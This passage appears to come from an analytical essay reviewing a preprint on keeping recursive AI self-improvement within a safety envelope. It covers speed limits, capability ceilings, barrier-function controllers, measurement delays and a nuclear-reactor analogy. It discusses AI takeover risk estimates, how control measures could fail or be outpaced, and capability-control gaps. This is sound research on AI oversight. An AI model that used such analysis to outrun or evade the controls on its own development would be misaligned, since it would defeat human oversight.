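A low total elasticity does not remove the need for a limit on capital. Suppose p = 0.5, m = K^0.5, and capital grows at the rate K^1.5. The total elasticity is then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is low enough to pass the preprint's decision rule. But capital becomes infinite in finite time, and the integral of m diverges by then, so capability becomes infinite too. The rule includes the total elasticity and the Osgood condition for φ, but omits the condition on m that Theorem 3 requires.

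The same rule has the division error mentioned earlier, so its limit would fall towards zero as capital exploded. A corrected rule would multiply φ(I) by m(t) and require m to have a finite integral over every finite period.

The limit on financing has to hold capital to exponential growth however much AI earns. Whether it would is an economic question. Jafari and colleagues propose estimating the financing terms from companies' disclosures, interest spreads and the profits of individual business segments, but those figures only describe what lenders and investors have been willing to do so far. If lenders and investors offered money at an ever faster rate as AI profits rose, g would rise with capability, and capital might again become infinite in the model.

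### Which growth the limit must cover

Theorem 5 is sound once the claim about bounded capability is removed, and Theorem 3 is sound if m meets its condition. Both still depend on something keeping the improvement rate under the limit.

The limit must also cover improvement from every source, including other laboratories. Suppose two laboratories share their discoveries, and each improves at a rate equal to its own capability multiplied by the other's. Each laboratory's rate has an elasticity of 1 with respect to its own capability when the other's is held fixed. But if they start with equal capability I, both follow dI/dt = I² and reach a singularity at the same time.

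Burtsev finds a similar effect in his model of AI research, although he studies whether small gains amplify, not whether growth is singular. His recursive reproduction number compares the boost that a gain gives to later research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains amplify if the number is above 1. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a number of 0.6 on their own, and each gets as strong a boost from the other's gains as from its own. By Burtsev's formula, their joint number is 1.2, so together they would amplify small gains even though each would look stable in isolation.

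Theorem 5 still holds when laboratories share discoveries, as long as the limit applies to each laboratory's actual improvement rate. A laboratory that imported a discovery would have to slow its own work enough to stay under the limit. An assurance based only on a laboratory's internal research would not cover improvement from imported discoveries.

The limit must take a different form if capability can jump. If capability rises only when a developer finishes a new model, as on Ord's staircase, the improvement rate is zero between models and undefined at each jump. Such a staircase satisfies dI/dt ≤ a(I) at almost every moment, even if it has a singularity. Theorem 5 therefore applies only if capability rises without jumps.

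Applying the integral to each step fixes this problem. A new model may replace the old one only if the time between them is at least as long as the increase in capability would take at the maximum permitted speed. Under a limit of 0.1 × I a month, a model that arrives six months after its predecessor could be at most 1.8 times as capable, and one that arrives after a year at most 3.3 times. Adding up the steps gives the same inequality as before, so the proof still holds.

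A singularity would remain impossible even if the controller breached the limit, unless the overshoot grew without bound. If the controller let the improvement rate reach ten times the limit, for example, growth would in effect be under a limit ten times as high, which is still an Osgood limit. But every minimum time in the table would shrink by a factor of ten. Under the limit proportional to I, a tenfold rise in capability could take ten weeks instead of nearly two years.

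## Is growth below a singularity slow enough to be safe?

Growth that never reaches a singularity can still be far too fast to manage. The limit a(I) = cI satisfies the Osgood condition for every value of c, including the value at which capability doubles every hour. At that rate, capability would grow almost 17 million-fold in a day without exceeding the limit.

Growth can also be slow without satisfying the Osgood condition, which takes no account of the rate constant k. If capability I starts at 1 and grows at the rate kI^1.001, it fails the condition for any positive k. With k = 1 per year, the singularity is 1,000 years away, but capability still rises about 23,200-fold in the first ten years because k is large. With k = 0.02 per year, growth starts at 2 per cent a year and the singularity is 50,000 years away.

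Ord points out that even a plain speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. He also considers growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued for a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, even though the pattern does not lead to a singularity.

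### Why speed could matter

Besides outrunning safety research and public debate, rapid progress could undermine a company's own safety policy, according to Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a research note that Ord cites. Staff have to test models more often and get outside approval for important decisions more quickly, and they have less time to explore what a new model can do before the next one arrives. If managers ignore the policy, a whistleblower may not have time to speak up.

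Fast growth also widens the gap between competitors. If two laboratories both improve by 10 per cent a month, one with a three-month lead has a system about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If both double every month, the same lead makes its system eight times as capable. Ord thinks this would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Rapid software progress could also make the race between laboratories harder to de-escalate. According to Forethought, laboratories can currently rule out extremely rapid progress by a rival because they know roughly how many chips it has. They would lose that reassurance if AI could produce rapid gains through better software alone.

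The economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a more formal argument in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company scales up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and can't scale it back down. The company learns about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success, or lose less from failure, than the rest of society.

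Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on scaling in each period, revised as information arrives, gives society the best worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. A company may choose to go slower than the cap because it might learn something that would make it want to stop, and society benefits from that caution too. This supports speed limits as a kind of rule, but the paper doesn't show that the limit should be strict or give a number for AI. The right cap depends on what the regulator believes about the technology, and a regulator who was almost sure it was harmless would set a very loose one.

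### The case against slowing down

Slow growth can still end in loss of control if a developer eventually builds a dangerous system without adequate safeguards. Slowing down can even add to the danger, as Gan (2026) argues in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. In Gan's model, step hazard depends on how far capability rises, whatever the speed, so spreading the same rise over more months leaves it unchanged and adds state hazard.

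For example, suppose the steps carry a total hazard of 0.2 and each month adds 0.01. For a total hazard H, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If the rise takes one year, the total is 0.32 and the chance is 27 per cent. If it takes three years, the total is 0.56 and the chance is 43 per cent. The two extra years help only if people use them to make AI safer, and in this example that work would have to reduce the average hazard by more than two-fifths just to match the one-year risk.

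In Gan's own scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if AI develops at full speed over 18 months. In the policy Gan studies most closely, a laboratory first puts all its computing into safety research and then follows the same full-speed path. The model assumes that computing doubles every six months, so a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety. One version of this policy reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 per cent, even at the lowest research productivity for which its guarantees hold.

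This result is a problem for rate control because a speed limit would forbid a policy that removes most of the risk. Under that policy, when the laboratory finally starts raising capability, it does so just as fast as it would have without regulation. But the result depends partly on the assumption that step hazard doesn't depend on speed, which leaves out the possibility that reviewers or whistleblowers run out of time. The numbers also come from other people's judgments, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

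Delay also harms the public. In the 8 per cent version, customers get no AI services for two years and lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central scenario assumes, the policy of this type with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose 4.1 per cent.

A rival could also use the delay to catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress relies on American models and algorithms. Slowing down might even lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft. But the group warns that a long international slowdown could leave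 a lot of computing power unused for AI development, which could drive a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

So the case for a speed limit depends heavily on when it provides extra time and how people use that time. AI Futures Project would rather have the extra months late in an intelligence explosion, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research. Fixed restrictions on research computing cause most of their delay too early. A better envelope would lower the allowed monthly percentage rise as capability increased.

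### Four stricter limits

The table compares four ways to limit growth more tightly than the Osgood condition does.

| Limit | Largest possible rise in two years | What a regulator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grows by at most 10 per cent a month | 9.8-fold | Capability, on a scale where percentages mean something |
| Capability never exceeds ten times its present level | Tenfold, possibly in a day | Which systems are above the line, and whether the line is low enough |
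| Each new generation takes at least six months | No maximum, but only four generations | When each generation begins and ends |
| Capability grows no faster than oversight | Depends on how fast oversight improves | Capability and oversight, on a common scale |

A percentage limit gives people a known minimum time to prepare for each level of capability, which is useful only if they do prepare.

A ceiling on capability keeps AI below a dangerous level if someone has identified that level beforehand. Compliance is also easier to measure, because the regulator only has to decide whether a system is above or below a reference point. But state hazard continues under the ceiling, and raising the ceiling could permit a sudden jump.

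A minimum generation time requires no measure of capability. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves on the last. Four generations raise capability about fivefold if each improves it by half, and 10,000-fold if each improves it tenfold. Developers might also save up improvements while they wait and put them all into the next model, which would make the jumps between models larger.

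AI Futures Project proposes a related rule under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This fixed delay in the feedback loop rules out a singularity. The rule would slow progress most if AI was contributing heavily to research, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much might accept it. The public would also probably get access to new models before companies could use them to build the next ones.

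### Keeping pace with oversight

The last limit in the table comes closest to what people want from a safety envelope, which is to remain able to control AI as it improves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a capability-control gap:

G = I − C

Here C is the combined ability of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. The gap doesn't widen as long as dI/dt is no greater than dC/dt.

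Suppose we could measure capability and control on the same scale, and control was adequate whenever G, capability minus control, was below zero. Capability starts at 50 points and control at 60, so G is −10. If capability rises by 4 points a month and control by 2, G reaches zero after five months. If capability were not allowed to grow faster than control, it could rise by only 2 points a month, and G would stay at −10.

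But if capability started at 70, G would stay at +10. Control would be inadequate throughout, even though the developer obeyed the limit every month. This kind of limit preserves the initial safety margin, so a regulator must first establish that one exists.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the formula only as shorthand because nobody has a common scale for capability and control. Without one, changing the units can change the answer. If we measured control in points half as large, it would start at 120 and rise by 4 points a month. The gap in the first example would then stop widening, even though the AI and its safeguards had not changed.

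They would usually assess each type of failure separately, because a combined score could let strong protection against one type hide a lack of protection against another. They add that a widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the safety margin is large, and that neither the gap nor its growth gives a probability of catastrophe.

Tying capability to oversight also doesn't guarantee that growth stays below a singularity. AI systems can help with oversight, so oversight capacity C might grow faster as capability I rises. If C grew at a rate of I², the limit would allow capability to grow at that rate too.

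A more practical version could compare times instead of scores. Sienicki and Sienicki contrast the interval between important changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess each change and respond to it. A regulator could require the interval to be at least as long as the response time. If assessing a model and updating its safeguards took eight months, the next model couldn't follow for at least eight months. The regulator would need to judge when the response was good enough, but wouldn't need to measure capability and control on the same scale. The rule would sometimes cause needless delay, because existing safeguards may already cover a new model.

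### Who has proposed a number?

Several people have proposed numerical limits, but none derived the number from a measured safe rate of progress. An early proposal, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, would have capped growth in the computing used to train AI models at 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. An OOM is a factor of ten, so the target allows growth of 58 per cent a year. Under it, GPT-4 would have come out in March 2029 instead of March 2023.

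According to the discussion of the post, the target is based on the growth rate in machine learning before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the deep-learning boom. One commenter argued that the limit should be slightly faster than Moore's law, because otherwise a large surplus of computing would build up. The target seems fast enough, since it allows a doubling every 18 months and the post puts Moore's law at a doubling every two years. But it limits only one input, so capability could still rise quickly if developers found better algorithms.

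Forethought's note focuses on those improvements. It treats AI as very dangerous if it could make a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. At that pace, if the computing needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every year, it would halve every four months. The note compares the resulting eightfold gain in a year to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without using more computing. It also argues that a threefold speed-up would probably require AI to automate more than 75 per cent of AI research tasks, and that even faster progress might soon follow.

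Forethought proposes that laboratories pause when the pace of progress has doubled, unless they already have strong protections in place, to leave some warning time. They would pause after three years' worth of progress in 18 months, a period long enough to make a lucky streak a less likely explanation. One proposed protection is a speed limit, which each laboratory would set based on how fast it could safely advance with its existing procedures. The note gives no number for this limit, and a laboratory could exceed it to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

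*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure that all companies could share, instead of a multiple fixed in advance. Evaluators would choose a measure of AI progress, establish its usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This can detect an acceleration, but it will not raise an alarm if the usual trend is already too fast.

AI Futures Project gives the most detailed numbers. Besides the nine-month delay, it suggests that companies could be required to use at least 70 per cent of their computing to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities. In the long term, it would prefer to limit danger directly by having independent assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The company might have to keep that risk below 1 per cent a month.

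The group offers the 1 per cent figure as an example. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 per cent risk of AI permanently taking control. It guesses that regulation could reduce this risk to around 40 per cent without letting China take the lead. Dividing that risk among three companies gives an average of roughly 1 per cent each per month. The group acknowledges that this is enormously high compared with aviation, where the American regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

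The calculation works only if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months. If regulation stretched it to 30 months, three companies each running a 1 per cent risk every month would have a combined risk of about 60 per cent. To keep the total at 40 per cent, each company's limit would have to be about 0.6 per cent a month.

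## How would a feedback controller keep improvement inside the envelope?

To keep AI development within a limit, a controller must keep adjusting its levers in response to measurements for as long as the limit applies. In a 2025 preprint, Jafari and colleagues list the measurements and the levers but don't give a rule for setting the levers from the measurements. Control theory offers standard ways to design such a rule, but they depend on how quickly the levers take effect and how old the measurements are.

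### Sensors and levers

The proposed controller would read eight signals from a data centre at regular intervals. Seven describe the machinery: electrical power, temperature, the margin before overheating, network bandwidth, memory bandwidth, sustained computing throughput and the share of the hardware in use. The eighth is a capability score calculated from benchmark results. Jafari and colleagues give the interval in seconds, which suits power readings better than benchmark results. The limit is on capability, but the capability score would change only when someone tested a new or updated model, far less often than the other seven signals.

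The controller would use power, temperature and bandwidth readings to calculate the service rate, which is how much training the facility can support. The service rate is the smallest of three figures, one each for power, network and memory, so a lever lowers it only by acting on the bottleneck. If power could support 10 units of training, memory 8 and the network 6, the service rate would be 6, and cutting power by 30 per cent would not change it.

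The levers are a power cap, a job throttle, the batch size, the learning rate, a cap on incoming data and an evaluation gate. Each would have a lowest and a highest setting and a maximum speed at which it could move between them. Jafari and colleagues also assume that the controller may use any setting between two permitted ones. A power cap meets this assumption, but an evaluation gate that either passes or blocks a model does not, unless the controller can gradually raise the pass mark. The learning rate poses a different problem, because lowering it slows some training runs but rescues others that have become unstable, so it might be unclear whether the controller should raise or lower it.

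Jafari and colleagues omit several topics, including barrier certificates, throttling and robustness, although their conclusion presents the certificates and throttling policies as results. They leave systems with delays to future work. Other work also lacks a worked-out controller. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still lists developing ways to "steer and constrain" an intelligence explosion among the urgent tasks for policymakers. The controller below is therefore a reconstruction from control theory, and Jafari and colleagues may have had a different one in mind.

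### Staying inside a boundary

Barrier certificates belong to a family of methods that Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada developed further, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016). The aim is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts inside a permitted region stays inside it. The designer describes the region with a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller then has to satisfy

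dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may shrink quickly. Near the edge it may shrink only slowly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all.

A ceiling on capability, Imax, is the simplest case. The barrier function is the distance to the ceiling, h = Imax − I, and the condition becomes

dI/dt ≤ κ(Imax − I)

Suppose the ceiling is 100 points and κ is 0.5 per month. Capability may then rise by 40 points a month when it is at 20, by 5 when it is at 90, and by half a point when it is at 99. A laboratory that started at 20 and always used its full allowance would reach 51 after one month, 89 after four and 99.8 after a year, but never 100.

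Most of the time the controller would not intervene. If the laboratory's capability grows by 10 per cent a month when unrestricted, the condition first restricts it at about 83 points, when the ceiling is two months away at the current speed. A larger κ delays the intervention. With κ at 5 per month, the controller does not intervene until capability reaches 98 points, only six days from the ceiling at the current speed.

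### Choosing a setting

Several settings may satisfy the condition, so the controller needs a way to choose. The usual one, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states in general form, is to solve a small optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise (u − u_wanted)², subject to the barrier condition

Here u is the lever setting and u_wanted is the setting the operator would choose without a limit. A car's adaptive cruise control works on the same principle if it holds the driver's chosen speed until the car in front gets too close, then slows only as much as it must.

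With one throttle, the right setting is easy to calculate by hand. At 80 points and full speed (u = 1), the laboratory would improve by 8 points a month. The condition allows 10, so the throttle stays fully open. At 90 points, the laboratory would improve by 9 points a month at full speed, but the condition allows only 5, so the controller reduces the throttle to u = 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

With two throttles, the optimisation divides the reduction between them. Suppose that, of the 9 points a month, fully closing a job throttle would remove 4 and fully closing a data cap would remove 2. To remove the required 4 points with the smallest sum of squared changes, the controller would close the job throttle by 80 per cent and the data cap by 40 per cent. Closing only the job throttle would also remove 4 points, but the sum of squares would be larger. A laboratory that especially wanted to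 avoid data restrictions could give them a greater weight.

A speed limit is simpler to enforce than a ceiling if the throttle acts on the improvement rate immediately. The limit dI/dt ≤ a(I) then constrains the throttle directly, so the controller can include it in the optimisation without a barrier function.

Using a timetable instead would allow short bursts of rapid improvement. In that case, h would be the highest capability permitted by today's date minus the actual capability. If the limit started at 1 and rose continuously at 10 per cent a month, it would reach 3.3 after a year. If a laboratory had reached only 2 by then, and κ were again 0.5 per month, the barrier condition would at first let it improve at about 50 per cent a month, five times as fast as the limit itself. The permitted rate would fall as the gap closed, to about 27 per cent after one month.

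### Controlling a system that nobody can model

All these calculations use the effect of a throttle setting on the improvement rate. This effect depends on the unknown function F, so it has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate causes an error in the setting. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances of this kind stays within a somewhat enlarged region.

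In the example with a ceiling, if unexpected discoveries can add d points a month to the rate that the controller planned for, capability may exceed the ceiling Imax by as much as d/κ. For discoveries worth 2 points a month, capability may reach 104 when κ is 0.5 and 100.4 when κ is 5. The larger κ therefore keeps the overshoot smaller, provided the lever works within six days.

Another approach adjusts the throttle from measured growth and needs hardly any model. If capability rose by 12 per cent last month and the limit is 10 per cent, the controller multiplies the throttle setting by 10/12. This rule works without knowledge of F, but only if the improvement rate is roughly proportional to the throttle setting. The controller also responds only after a breach has happened, and its corrections are no more accurate than the measured rate.

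### Levers that act late

Many levers wouldn't change the improvement rate directly. For example, a restriction on buying chips slows the growth of a laboratory's computing, but the laboratory keeps the chips it already has. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the basic barrier condition works only if the lever appears in the expression for dh/dt. If it doesn't, no setting of the lever can enforce the condition, even if its strength is unlimited. Control theorists have developed higher-order barrier functions for such cases.

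Some restrictions set the rate of improvement directly, while others only reduce it gradually, as a brake slows a car. Suppose capability is rising by 10 points a month, and the strongest available restriction lowers that rate by 2 points a month for each month it is in force. Improvement then takes five months to stop, during which capability rises by another 25 points. To stay within a ceiling of 100, the controller has to apply the restriction by the time capability reaches 75. The preprint's limits on how fast levers can move also force the controller to act early, because even a restriction that acts directly on the rate of improvement takes time to tighten.

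If the controller waits until capability reaches 90, it needs to lower the speed by 5 points a month, every month, but the lever can lower it by only 2. The optimisation then has no solution, and capability reaches 115 even if the controller applies the strongest restriction from that moment on. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety conditions and the limits of the levers. For linear systems, it works out which states the controller must keep the system within so that a solution continues to exist.

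For the braking example, those are the states in which

(dI/dt)² ≤ 4 × (100 − I)

Improvement must be no faster than 10 points a month at a capability of 75, and no faster than 6.3 at 90. Because the lever acts slowly, keeping capability under a ceiling also requires limiting how fast it improves. But the calculation assumes the lever always slows improvement by the same amount. If AI systems are accelerating their own development, part of the lever's effect only offsets that acceleration, so the controller has to start slowing improvement even earlier.

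### A throttle on explosive growth

The difficulty increases when the underlying growth is singular. Let capability follow

dI/dt = u × I^1.5

per year, where the throttle setting u lies between 0 and 1. With the throttle fully open and a starting capability of 1, the singularity occurs after two years. Suppose the safety envelope is a(I) = I, so that capability may grow e-fold, or about 2.7 times, each year. The controller then has to keep u at or below 1/√I.

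The table follows a laboratory that always grows as fast as the envelope allows. The last column gives the time left in the model if the throttle suddenly opened fully, which is 2/√I years.

| Capability | Reached after | Highest permitted throttle setting | Time to singularity if the throttle opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 100% | 2 years |
| 4 | 1.4 years | 50% | 1 year |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 10% | 73 days |
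| 400 | 6.0 years | 5% | 37 days |
| 10,000 | 9.2 years | 1% | 7.3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 years | 0.1% | 18 hours |

Someone who watched only the growth rate would see steady progress within the permitted limit for the whole 14 years, even though the tendency to explode, held back by the throttle, would have grown a thousandfold.

No real throttle can keep closing indefinitely. Some research might continue on computers outside the scheme, or simply in the staff's own thinking. If u cannot go below 5 per cent, the controller can no longer keep growth inside the envelope once capability reaches 400, after about six years. Growth then follows 0.05 × I^1.5, and the model reaches its singularity two years later. Capability quadruples to 1,600 in the first of those two years, whereas the envelope would have allowed less than 1,100.

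Lowering the throttle's minimum setting delays the failure slightly. If the minimum is 2.5 per cent instead of 5, control lasts until capability reaches 1,600, which is only 1.4 years later. Each further halving adds another 1.4 years, and the singularity always follows two years after control fails. Even with a minimum of 1 per cent, the singularity would arrive a little after year 11.

A minimum cycle time would prevent the singularity, as Ord's argument shows, but capability would still outgrow the envelope once the controller had turned the throttle down to its lowest setting.

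### How often to measure, and how late

A controller that updates the throttle at intervals lets growth drift above the limit between updates, because a fixed setting allows faster growth as capability rises. In this model, growth that starts exactly at the limit exceeds it by 4 per cent after a month, 14 per cent after a quarter and 100 per cent after a year. If the throttle stays unchanged for two years, capability becomes infinite.

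These figures are the same at every capability level because the throttle has already slowed the process to the permitted speed. A controller could therefore keep the same schedule for years. It could also avoid the drift by closing the throttle further than necessary at each update, by 4 per cent if the next update is a month away and 20 per cent if it is six months away.

An inspection schedule based on how fast capability is rising would be far too slow to protect against a broken or disabled throttle. If the throttle sticks open, the last column of the table shows how much time is left. Quarterly inspections would come in time only while capability was below 64, which is roughly the first four years. By the time capability reached a million, even daily inspections could be too late.

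Out-of-date measurements are a bigger problem than infrequent ones. Suppose the controller adjusts the throttle continuously but always works from old capability figures, perhaps because evaluators need time to test each model. The throttle setting would then suit an earlier, less capable system. Growth settles 4 per cent above the limit if the figures are one month old, 16 per cent above if they are three months old, and 43 per cent above if they are six months old.

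If the delay exceeds 8.8 months, growth keeps accelerating because the throttle always closes too late, and the model reaches a singularity even though the throttle can be turned down without limit. The longest tolerable delay is shorter when the underlying process is more explosive. For dI/dt = u × I^p with the same envelope, it is 1/(e(p − 1)) years, or 4.4 months if p is 2. Halving the growth rate that the envelope allows would double the longest tolerable delay.

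A designer who knew the delay and the exponent p could compensate for the delay. If the figures are six months old and p = 1.5, setting the throttle at 78 per cent of the value calculated from them brings growth back to the limit. But this requires knowing F, which feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

The rule based on measured growth fails in a different way. Suppose growth is 12 per cent a month, the limit is 10, and each month's figure takes six months to arrive. The controller would receive six successive readings of 12 per cent and multiply the throttle by 10/12 each time, because none of its corrections would have shown up yet. The throttle would fall to a third of its original setting and growth to about 4 per cent a month. The next reading would be 10 per cent and the one after it about 8, so within about two months the controller would begin opening the throttle again. With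 figures still six months old, it would keep opening the throttle until growth was back above the limit. Making smaller corrections or waiting between them would fix this, but either would let the original breach last longer.

### The reactor precedent

Nuclear reactors are the best-known example of people controlling a process that could run away far faster than they can react. Ord takes the term "generation time" partly from nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one fission and the fissions it causes.

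Fission releases most of its neutrons almost immediately. In a typical water-cooled reactor, these neutrons cause the next fissions within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were only 0.1 per cent larger than the last, the power would rise about 22,000-fold in a second, which is too fast for any mechanical control.

Control is possible because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235 come out late. Fragments of the split atoms release them as they decay, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to nearly a tenth of a second. With the same 0.1 per cent excess, the power now takes about a minute to double, which gives operators or automatic systems time to move the control rods.

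Slow stages in AI development could help in the same way. In Burtsev's model, when research is so fast that the delay in the loop is the main brake, the effect of a small gain grows at the rate

ln R/τ

where R is the recursive reproduction number and τ is the delay. For R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect doubles every 1.9 years. If the delay were one day, it would double every four days. A delay inside the improvement loop therefore gives the controller time, whereas a delay in the controller's own measurements uses that time up.

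The delayed neutrons help only as long as the chain reaction depends on them. If the prompt neutrons alone can sustain it, the power rises at the rate set by the prompt neutrons. This happens when each generation is more than about 0.65 per cent larger than the last. Reactor designers know this threshold from physics and keep reactors well below it.

Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI, where some loops are far faster than others. Suppose R is 1.2 in total, with 1.1 coming from a six-month loop of training new models and 0.1 from a one-day loop of agents rewriting their own software. Burtsev's formula, extended to two loops, then implies that the effect of a small gain doubles every 21 months. If the shares were swapped, it would double every week, because the fast loop could sustain growth without the slow one. A laboratory might move from the first case to the second just because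 its agents got better at improving their own software, and a controller designed for the slow loop would then be useless.

Crossing the first threshold, R = 1, might also go unnoticed. Burtsev finds that the rate of amplification rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1, so at first the change looks like ordinary acceleration. Reactor operators, by contrast, can measure the neutron level directly and almost instantly.

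Reactors also have a physical safeguard that AI development may lack. In most commercial designs, rising fuel and water temperatures dampen the chain reaction, so a surge in power tends to limit itself before anyone moves a control rod. The closest equivalent in AI is that further progress may get harder, but nobody has designed that effect and it may come too late.

The levers for AI development also differ from a reactor's. Inserting control rods cuts a reactor's power within seconds, although the fuel still gives off some heat. Halting AI development only stops capability from rising further. In the braking example, a controller that started too late let capability reach 115, above the ceiling of 100, and halting all development at that point would leave it at 115. Lowering it would require withdrawing the models, and the laboratory's staff would still know how to build them.

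## Can the improvement rate be measured well enough?

A controller that limits AI progress needs measurements of capability and of how fast it is rising. Evaluators have to infer capability from test results, and their estimate depends on which tests they choose and how they convert the scores to a scale.

Jafari and colleagues would use the two numbers to check that improvement stays under its limit. They would also use them for a much harder task, estimating the elasticity p accurately enough to decide whether growth could become singular.

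### A scale with a maximum

The preprint builds its scale from a fixed set of benchmark tests. On each test a model has a loss, L, a positive number that measures its errors and falls as the model improves. Each test also has a floor, L*, which is the loss that even a perfect system would have because part of what the test asks for is unpredictable. Capability is the weighted average of ln(L/L*) across the tests, with the sign reversed so that better models score higher, and then shifted so that it is zero on a chosen reference date. The shift makes the floor cancel out of the formula, which leaves

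I = Σ w × ln(L_ref/L)

Here w is the weight of a test and L_ref is the loss on the reference date. Capability goes up by 1 each time the geometric average loss falls to 37 per cent of what it was.

Suppose there is only one test, with a reference loss of 3 and a floor of 1.5. A model with a loss of 2 has a capability of 0.41, and a model with a loss of 1.6 has a capability of 0.63. A perfect model has a capability of 0.69, and no model can do better. Capability on this scale can never become infinite, whatever AI systems learn to do. Theorem 1, which predicts a singularity, can therefore never apply, and Theorem 2 rules out something that the scale had already made impossible. (The preprint also counts an infinite improvement rate at a finite capability as a singularity, which this scale would allow.)

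When models approach the best possible score on a test, large advances hardly change their scores, so developers could go as fast as they liked without breaching a speed limit. Evaluators would have to keep adding harder tests, and each new set would have its own scale. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated every cybersecurity evaluation that its developer, Anthropic, used.

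Jafari and colleagues would freeze the prompts, random seeds and test questions, but scores also depend on the software around the model. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with one set of supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral set. If we treat the shortfall from 100 per cent as the loss, the two results are 5.9 units apart on the preprint's scale. Evaluators could avoid this by always using the same software, but then they would miss improvements from better software, which is one of the feedback loops they want to watch.

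### The exponent depends on where zero is

Jafari and colleagues state that p stays the same when the scale is stretched or shifted, the tests are reweighted or the losses are rescaled. Stretching is harmless, because doubling every value leaves all percentages the same, but shifting the scale adds a constant to every value, which changes the percentages.

If capability grows at the rate dI/dt = I, p is 1. Adding 10 to every capability score changes p, although nothing about the AI has changed. A system that used to score 1 now scores 11, but it still improves at a rate of 1. A one per cent rise in its score is now 0.11 points, which raises the improvement rate to 1.11, or by 11 per cent, so p is now 11. The distortion shrinks at higher levels (when the original score is 100, the shifted scale gives a p of 1.1), so shifting the scale can't create or remove a singularity. But evaluators have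 to estimate p at today's level, where the distortion may still be large.

The preprint's choice of zero point biases p downward, which makes growth look safer than it is. Capability is zero on the reference date, so its logarithm, and therefore p, is undefined. Shortly afterwards, even a large percentage rise in capability is tiny in absolute terms, so p is close to zero however explosive the growth is. If dI/dt = (1 + I)², for example, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, but p is only 0.18 when I is 0.1 and doesn't exceed 1 until I exceeds 1. Someone who relied on p would call this growth safe for the first half of the time before the singularity.

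### What a change of scale leaves alone

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does, as with capability and its logarithm. Growth is singular on both of two similar measures or on neither, so evaluators can check for singular growth without first deciding which scale is more natural.

Two measures are not similar if the whole range of one corresponds to a finite range of the other. Ord's example compares the average time a system works before making a mistake with the percentage of answers it gets right. The average time goes to infinity when the percentage reaches 100, but a system that is always right is not paradoxical.

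He thinks the best-known measure of AI progress behaves similarly. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes with a given probability, often 50 per cent. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of ruining a task in each hour of work. Its 50 per cent horizon is then 6.6 hours. If that chance falls by one percentage point a month, the horizon is 14 hours after five months, 69 hours after nine and infinite after ten. The graph has a vertical asymptote only because the model has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task. The model could still be poor at learning from few examples, or at anything else the tasks don't require.

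Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, one that comes from the choice of measure. The first mathematical description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it wasn't real. Ord warns that "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, could mislead people in a similar way. Even unlimited computing might not produce good results in fields where nobody can check answers automatically.

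### A test that noisy data pass

Jafari and colleagues would estimate p by plotting the logarithm of the improvement rate against the logarithm of capability over a recent period and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. They would repeat this as new data arrived.

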